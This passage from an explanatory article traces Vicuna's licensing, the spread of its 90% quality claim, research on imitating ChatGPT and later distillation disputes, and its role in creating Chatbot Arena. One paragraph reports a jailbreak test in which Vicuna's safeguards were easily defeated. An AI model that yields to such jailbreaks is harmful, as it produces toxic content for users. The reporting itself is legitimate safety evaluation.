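- A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the release had to ask Meta for a separate licence. The test applied only to that month, so a company that grew past the limit later was unaffected.
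- Users had to follow Meta's acceptable use policy, which ruled out certain purposes.
- Nobody could use the model or its answers to improve any large language model outside the Llama 2 family. A developer who wanted to train a different model on Vicuna's answers, as LMSYS had trained Vicuna on ChatGPT's, would have broken this rule.

The Llama 2 licence could not settle the question about OpenAI's terms, because Meta could give permission only for its own model, and LMSYS still trained version 1.5 on ChatGPT's answers. If anything, the question became more pressing, since a commercial product is easier to describe as a competitor than a research demo is. The model card for v1.5 lists only the Llama 2 licence and still gives research as the primary use.

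### How open was Vicuna?

LMSYS called Vicuna an "open-source chatbot", but it is better described as an open-weight model, meaning that people can download its parameters, whatever the licence. "Open source" usually means that anyone may use the software for any purpose. The Open Source Initiative, in *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source*, objected that even the Llama 2 licence fails this test, because it restricts some companies and some uses. The first LLaMA licence was stricter still.

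The European Open Source AI Index, a database that assesses models part by part, says in its December 2025 entry that Vicuna's weights are available, its training code is well documented, and a peer-reviewed paper describes its training. The model card is minimal, and there is no datasheet, the standard document describing a dataset's origin and contents. Meta did not fully specify LLaMA's training data, and LMSYS did not release Vicuna's. The entry also lists v1.5 under a non-commercial licence, which contradicts LMSYS's own model card.

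LMSYS wrote in its announcement that it had no plan to release the dataset, and in later documentation that it would not. It gave no reason, though OpenAI's terms and users' privacy would both have been good reasons. It instead provided a file of dummy conversations for people who wanted to try the training code.

Others soon published conversations that could partly replace LMSYS's unreleased training data. By 12 April 2023, anon8231489123 had posted a collection called ShareGPT_Vicuna_unfiltered, and the copy with the disputed rights label had grown from 52,000 to 90,000 conversations. Because LMSYS had published its cleaning and training code, anyone with enough computing power could use these collections to train a similar model. But without LMSYS's own selection of conversations, they could not repeat the original training exactly or check what Vicuna had learned from.

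## How was Vicuna received, and what did it change?

Vicuna's results suggested that a few hundred dollars of fine-tuning could bring a free model close to ChatGPT, and some readers concluded that closed models would soon lose their lead. In May 2023, another Berkeley group argued that models of this kind had copied ChatGPT's style but little of its ability. Vicuna's more lasting influence was on research. Other teams built it into models that read images, and LMSYS created Chatbot Arena because it had trouble evaluating Vicuna.

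### How the 90% figure spread

In early coverage, the news site The Decoder twice repeated LMSYS's warning that the comparison was "non-scientific". MBZUAI, one of the universities behind the model, left out the warning in its statement of 11 April, *Collaboration releases Vicuna* (2023). It wrote that Vicuna's responses reached "90% of the subjective quality of ChatGPT" and concluded that a much cheaper chatbot did not have to be lower in quality.

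MBZUAI also compared Vicuna's $300 cost, which covered only the fine-tuning, with more than $4 million for training ChatGPT. People were enthusiastic about Vicuna, though, and within two weeks more than 12,000 had starred its code on GitHub, a website for sharing software.

### "We have no moat"

A Google engineer drew a much larger conclusion, arguing in an internal memo that free models would overtake both Google and OpenAI. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the leaked memo on 4 May 2023 in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. "Moat" is the investor Warren Buffett's term for a lasting advantage that keeps competitors out. Daniel (2023), in *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett’s decades-old economic moat theory*, named the memo's author as Luke Sernau and dated it to early April, but its timeline runs to 15 April, so Sernau must have finished or updated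 it later.

Sernau reasoned that the LLaMA leak had given outsiders a capable base model, and that a method called LoRA had made it cheap to fine-tune. LoRA leaves the model's large tables of numbers unchanged and trains a small correction to each:

new table = old table + A × B

If the old table has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it holds 25 million numbers. A can be 5,000 by 8 and B 8 by 5,000, so together they hold 80,000, about 300 times fewer. (LMSYS did not use this shortcut for Vicuna and adjusted every parameter.) People could also add one correction on top of another. Sernau expected the accumulated corrections to improve models faster than a company could by retraining a giant model from the beginning, so that customers would have no reason to pay for a restricted product.

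Vicuna was one of the memo's main examples. The memo's entry on Vicuna gives the $300 cost and dates the release to 19 March, eleven days too early. Sernau called the evaluation method "suspect" but judged the model "materially better than earlier variants". Despite this doubt, Sernau wrote elsewhere in the memo that the best open models were "already largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT". Patel and Ahmad said they disagreed with the memo, as did other researchers they had asked.

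### Did imitation copy ability or only style?

Three weeks later, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this reasoning directly. Seven of its eight authors had also worked on Koala, the other Berkeley chatbot trained on ShareGPT. The paper cited both Vicuna's 90% claim and the memo but did not test Vicuna. Instead, the team trained its own imitation models, which are fine-tuned on a stronger model's outputs without access to that model's parameters.

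The 2023 paper "The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" tested models trained to imitate ChatGPT. Its main dataset combined about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations with 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges from public chat servers. The researchers used it to fine-tune GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, and the two smallest LLaMA models. About 70 crowd workers then compared the results with ChatGPT's answers to 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

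Tests with right answers gave a different picture. Natural Questions asks for short facts of the kind found on Wikipedia, and ChatGPT scored 31 on it:

| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| ShareGPT and other public conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 questions resembling the test | 22 | 27 |

Training on general conversations made the models worse at this test. Training on ChatGPT's answers to similar questions closed about a third of the gap for the smaller model and nearly two thirds for the larger. Part of both changes may be due to answer format, because the scoring requires an exact match. A model trained to answer in paragraphs can lose points even when its answer contains the right fact, and training on answers of a few words avoids this problem. Gudibande and colleagues attributed part of the decline to the mismatch between conversational training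 and the tests. But they also found no improvement in coding or on MMLU, however much conversation data they added.

The imitation models did come to resemble ChatGPT more closely. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, plain LLaMA also did so 13% of the time, the model with the most imitation data 81%, and ChatGPT itself, when asked again, 83%. The share of answers that GPT-4 judged authoritative in tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, a user asked how one machine-learning method improves on another. The imitation model gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but the content was completely wrong. Crowd workers without the relevant training could easily miss that. The researchers had left coding questions out of the human comparison because crowd workers could not judge them reliably.

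Gudibande and colleagues explained the pattern by arguing that a model learns most of what it knows in its original training, which used about a thousand times more data than fine-tuning. Fine-tuning mainly teaches it to use that knowledge. Imitating a better-informed model could even do harm, because training on answers that contain facts the model never learned teaches it to make confident statements whether or not it knows the facts. The researchers concluded that open developers should build better base models, and that a company with a large lead in its base model did have a moat.

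Some of ChatGPT's caution carried over too. On a test designed to provoke toxic text, the imitation models produced less of it than plain LLaMA, because they had learned to decline as ChatGPT did. Vicuna's caution was easy to get around, however. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* tested several chatbots with 50 jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 66% of the replies from Vicuna-13B v1.5, against 34% for GPT-3.5 and 16% for Meta's own chat version of Llama 2.

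### LMSYS's experiment with the data

Zheng and colleagues at LMSYS reached a partly different result in June 2023. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on three versions of their ShareGPT collection. The smallest contained 3,000 conversations. To choose them, the team grouped long GPT-4 conversations by similarity and took the most typical one from each group.

| Training data | Tokens | MT-bench | MMLU |
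|---|---|---|---|
| None (LLaMA-7B) | – | 2.74 | 35.2 |
| 3,000 selected conversations | 4.8 million | 5.95 | 37.3 |
| First exchange of each segment | 184 million | 6.04 | 44.1 |
| Full collection | 370 million | 6.00 | 47.1 |

Training on about 1% of the data gave nearly the same MT-bench score as training on all of it. This supports the view that a model learns an assistant's style quickly. But the selected answers came from GPT-4, so their quality may have made up for their small number. The version trained only on the first exchange of each conversation did as well as the version trained on all the data, even though MT-bench includes follow-up questions.

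On MMLU the two groups disagree. Gudibande and colleagues saw no gain from ShareGPT data, while LMSYS saw a gain of almost 12 points that grew with the amount of data. LMSYS found a similar effect with Llama 2, whose 7-billion-parameter version rose from 42.4 to 49.8 when they turned it into Vicuna v1.5. Their recipes differed in several ways:

| | Gudibande and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues |
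|---|---|---|
| Passes through the data | 1 | 3 (5 for the selected set) |
| Learning rate | 2 × 10⁻³ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Segments per adjustment | 32 | 128 |
| Largest dataset | 150 million tokens, mixed sources | 370 million tokens, ShareGPT only |

The two learning rates, which look a hundred times apart, are not directly comparable because Gudibande and colleagues also scaled each adjustment by the size of the parameter. Neither group tried the other's settings, and the cause of the disagreement is unknown.

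Fine-tuning may have raised the MMLU score by helping LLaMA use facts it already had rather than by teaching it new ones, which would fit the explanation from Gudibande and colleagues. Some ShareGPT users may also have pasted MMLU questions into their conversations. LMSYS later warned of the same possibility in conversations from its own website.

### Distillation in 2025 and 2026

Imitation later produced better results, at least for reasoning. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, and fine-tuned smaller open models on about 800,000 examples prepared with it. One with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition. The same base model solved 47.0% when DeepSeek trained it by large-scale trial and error instead. Gudibande and colleagues had found that imitation works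 when the examples cover the task closely and the base model is strong, and DeepSeek's experiment met both conditions.

Training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs is now usually called distillation, and it has become a subject of dispute between American and Chinese companies. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic called distillation itself legitimate, since developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models, but objected to competitors using it to copy abilities at a fraction of the cost.

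Lawfare reported that Anthropic later accused operators it linked to Alibaba of a larger distillation campaign, involving 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. That alleged total is almost 40 times the roughly 750,000 exchanges in LMSYS's collection of 125,000 conversations. In September 2026, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

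The Chinese reply to the accusations has been that distillation is common practice. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian called distillation a widely adopted technique and the accusations an attempt to hold back a competitor. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, described borrowing in the other direction, with prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models.

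LMSYS did not need fraudulent accounts to collect ChatGPT's answers, because users had already posted them. Martindale (2026) noted in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that companies may be able to stop direct harvesting, but that buying conversations from third parties is much harder to prevent.

How much distillation contributes to Chinese AI is uncertain. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found increasingly sophisticated methods. In September 2026, U.S. agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting abilities from American models. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) pointed out that neither the agencies' advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure how much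 Chinese AI as a whole depends on distillation.

Open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by about four months, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Mozilla cites a four-month estimate from the research group Epoch AI and calculates 4.4 months itself from data on how long a task AI models can complete. Open models have come close, as Sernau predicted, but the gap reopens with each new generation of closed models, and his prediction that open models would overtake them has not yet come true.

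The key open-weight releases since 2023 listed in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) are mainly base models and chatbots from companies that train their own models, such as Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Cheap fine-tuning of someone else's model therefore doesn't account for most of this progress, which supports Gudibande and colleagues' advice to improve base models. But several of these companies have also been accused of distillation, which makes it hard to separate its effect from that of better base models.

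### What researchers built with Vicuna

Within three weeks of the announcement, two teams had used Vicuna to build chatbots that could discuss pictures. The software developer Willison (2023) described both in April. MiniGPT-4, from King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia, connected Vicuna-13B to BLIP-2, an existing image model. LLaVA did the same with CLIP, another image model.

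In such a system, the image model turns a picture into lists of numbers. A small connecting layer converts these into the form Vicuna uses for tokens, and Vicuna answers as if the picture were part of the text. The MiniGPT-4 team trained only the connecting layer, so its download was 45 megabytes, though users also needed Vicuna. Connecting a model in this way requires access to its parameters, which OpenAI did not offer for ChatGPT.

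LMSYS also tried using Vicuna to judge chatbot answers, as a cheap replacement for GPT-4. Without further training, Vicuna-13B often ignored the required output format, and it gave the same verdict at most 16% of the time when the order of the two answers was swapped. The team then trained it on 20,000 votes from Chatbot Arena and had it choose only between "A", "B" and "tie". Its consistency rose to 65%, the same as GPT-4's. Excluding ties, it agreed with human voters 85.5% of the time, compared with 87% for GPT-4.

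In a similar experiment, LMSYS trained Vicuna-7B to moderate content, using several thousand messages, most of them flagged as harmful, with explanations by GPT-4. On 110 difficult messages, its score rose from 0.35 to 0.65 out of 1, close to GPT-4's 0.71. The test was small, and LMSYS had picked toxic messages that OpenAI's moderation tool had missed. In both cases, training a small model for a single task brought it close to a much larger one on that task, as it had on Natural Questions.

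### From Vicuna to Chatbot Arena

Vicuna was difficult to evaluate because the usual tests did not measure what users noticed. Most tests used questions with short answers that a program could check, and a program had no answer key for open-ended ones. On MMLU, LLaMA-13B was only five points behind Vicuna-13B, but people strongly preferred Vicuna in conversation.

LMSYS improved the GPT-4 judge and also asked people to judge chatbots directly, in Chatbot Arena. The Arena had no fixed list of questions, so a model could not do well merely because 80 questions happened to suit it. The team added the anonymous contests to the website that already hosted the Vicuna demo, partly because a game with a public ranking would keep visitors coming back. The Arena had about 30,000 votes after a month.

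The website also supplied research data. The million conversations in *LMSYS-Chat-1M* came from about 210,000 IP addresses, a rough count of users, and covered more than 150 languages. Almost half of the conversations (490,712) were with Vicuna-13B, the site's default model. Coding and software were the most common subjects, and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged about 5% of the conversations.

LMSYS used these conversations to repeat the Vicuna experiment with different models as teachers. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 6.03 on MT-bench after training on 45,000 conversations with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, close to Vicuna v1.5's 6.17. It scored 5.86 after training on 39,000 open-model conversations chosen by visitors' votes. The weaker open-model teachers made a bigger difference on MMLU, where the score fell from 47.7 to 45.0.

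Chatbot Arena outlasted Vicuna, the model that had prompted it. By June 2026 it was a company called Arena, with more than 10 million votes and $100 million in annualized revenue from evaluating models for AI developers and other businesses, according to Constantin (2026) in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*.
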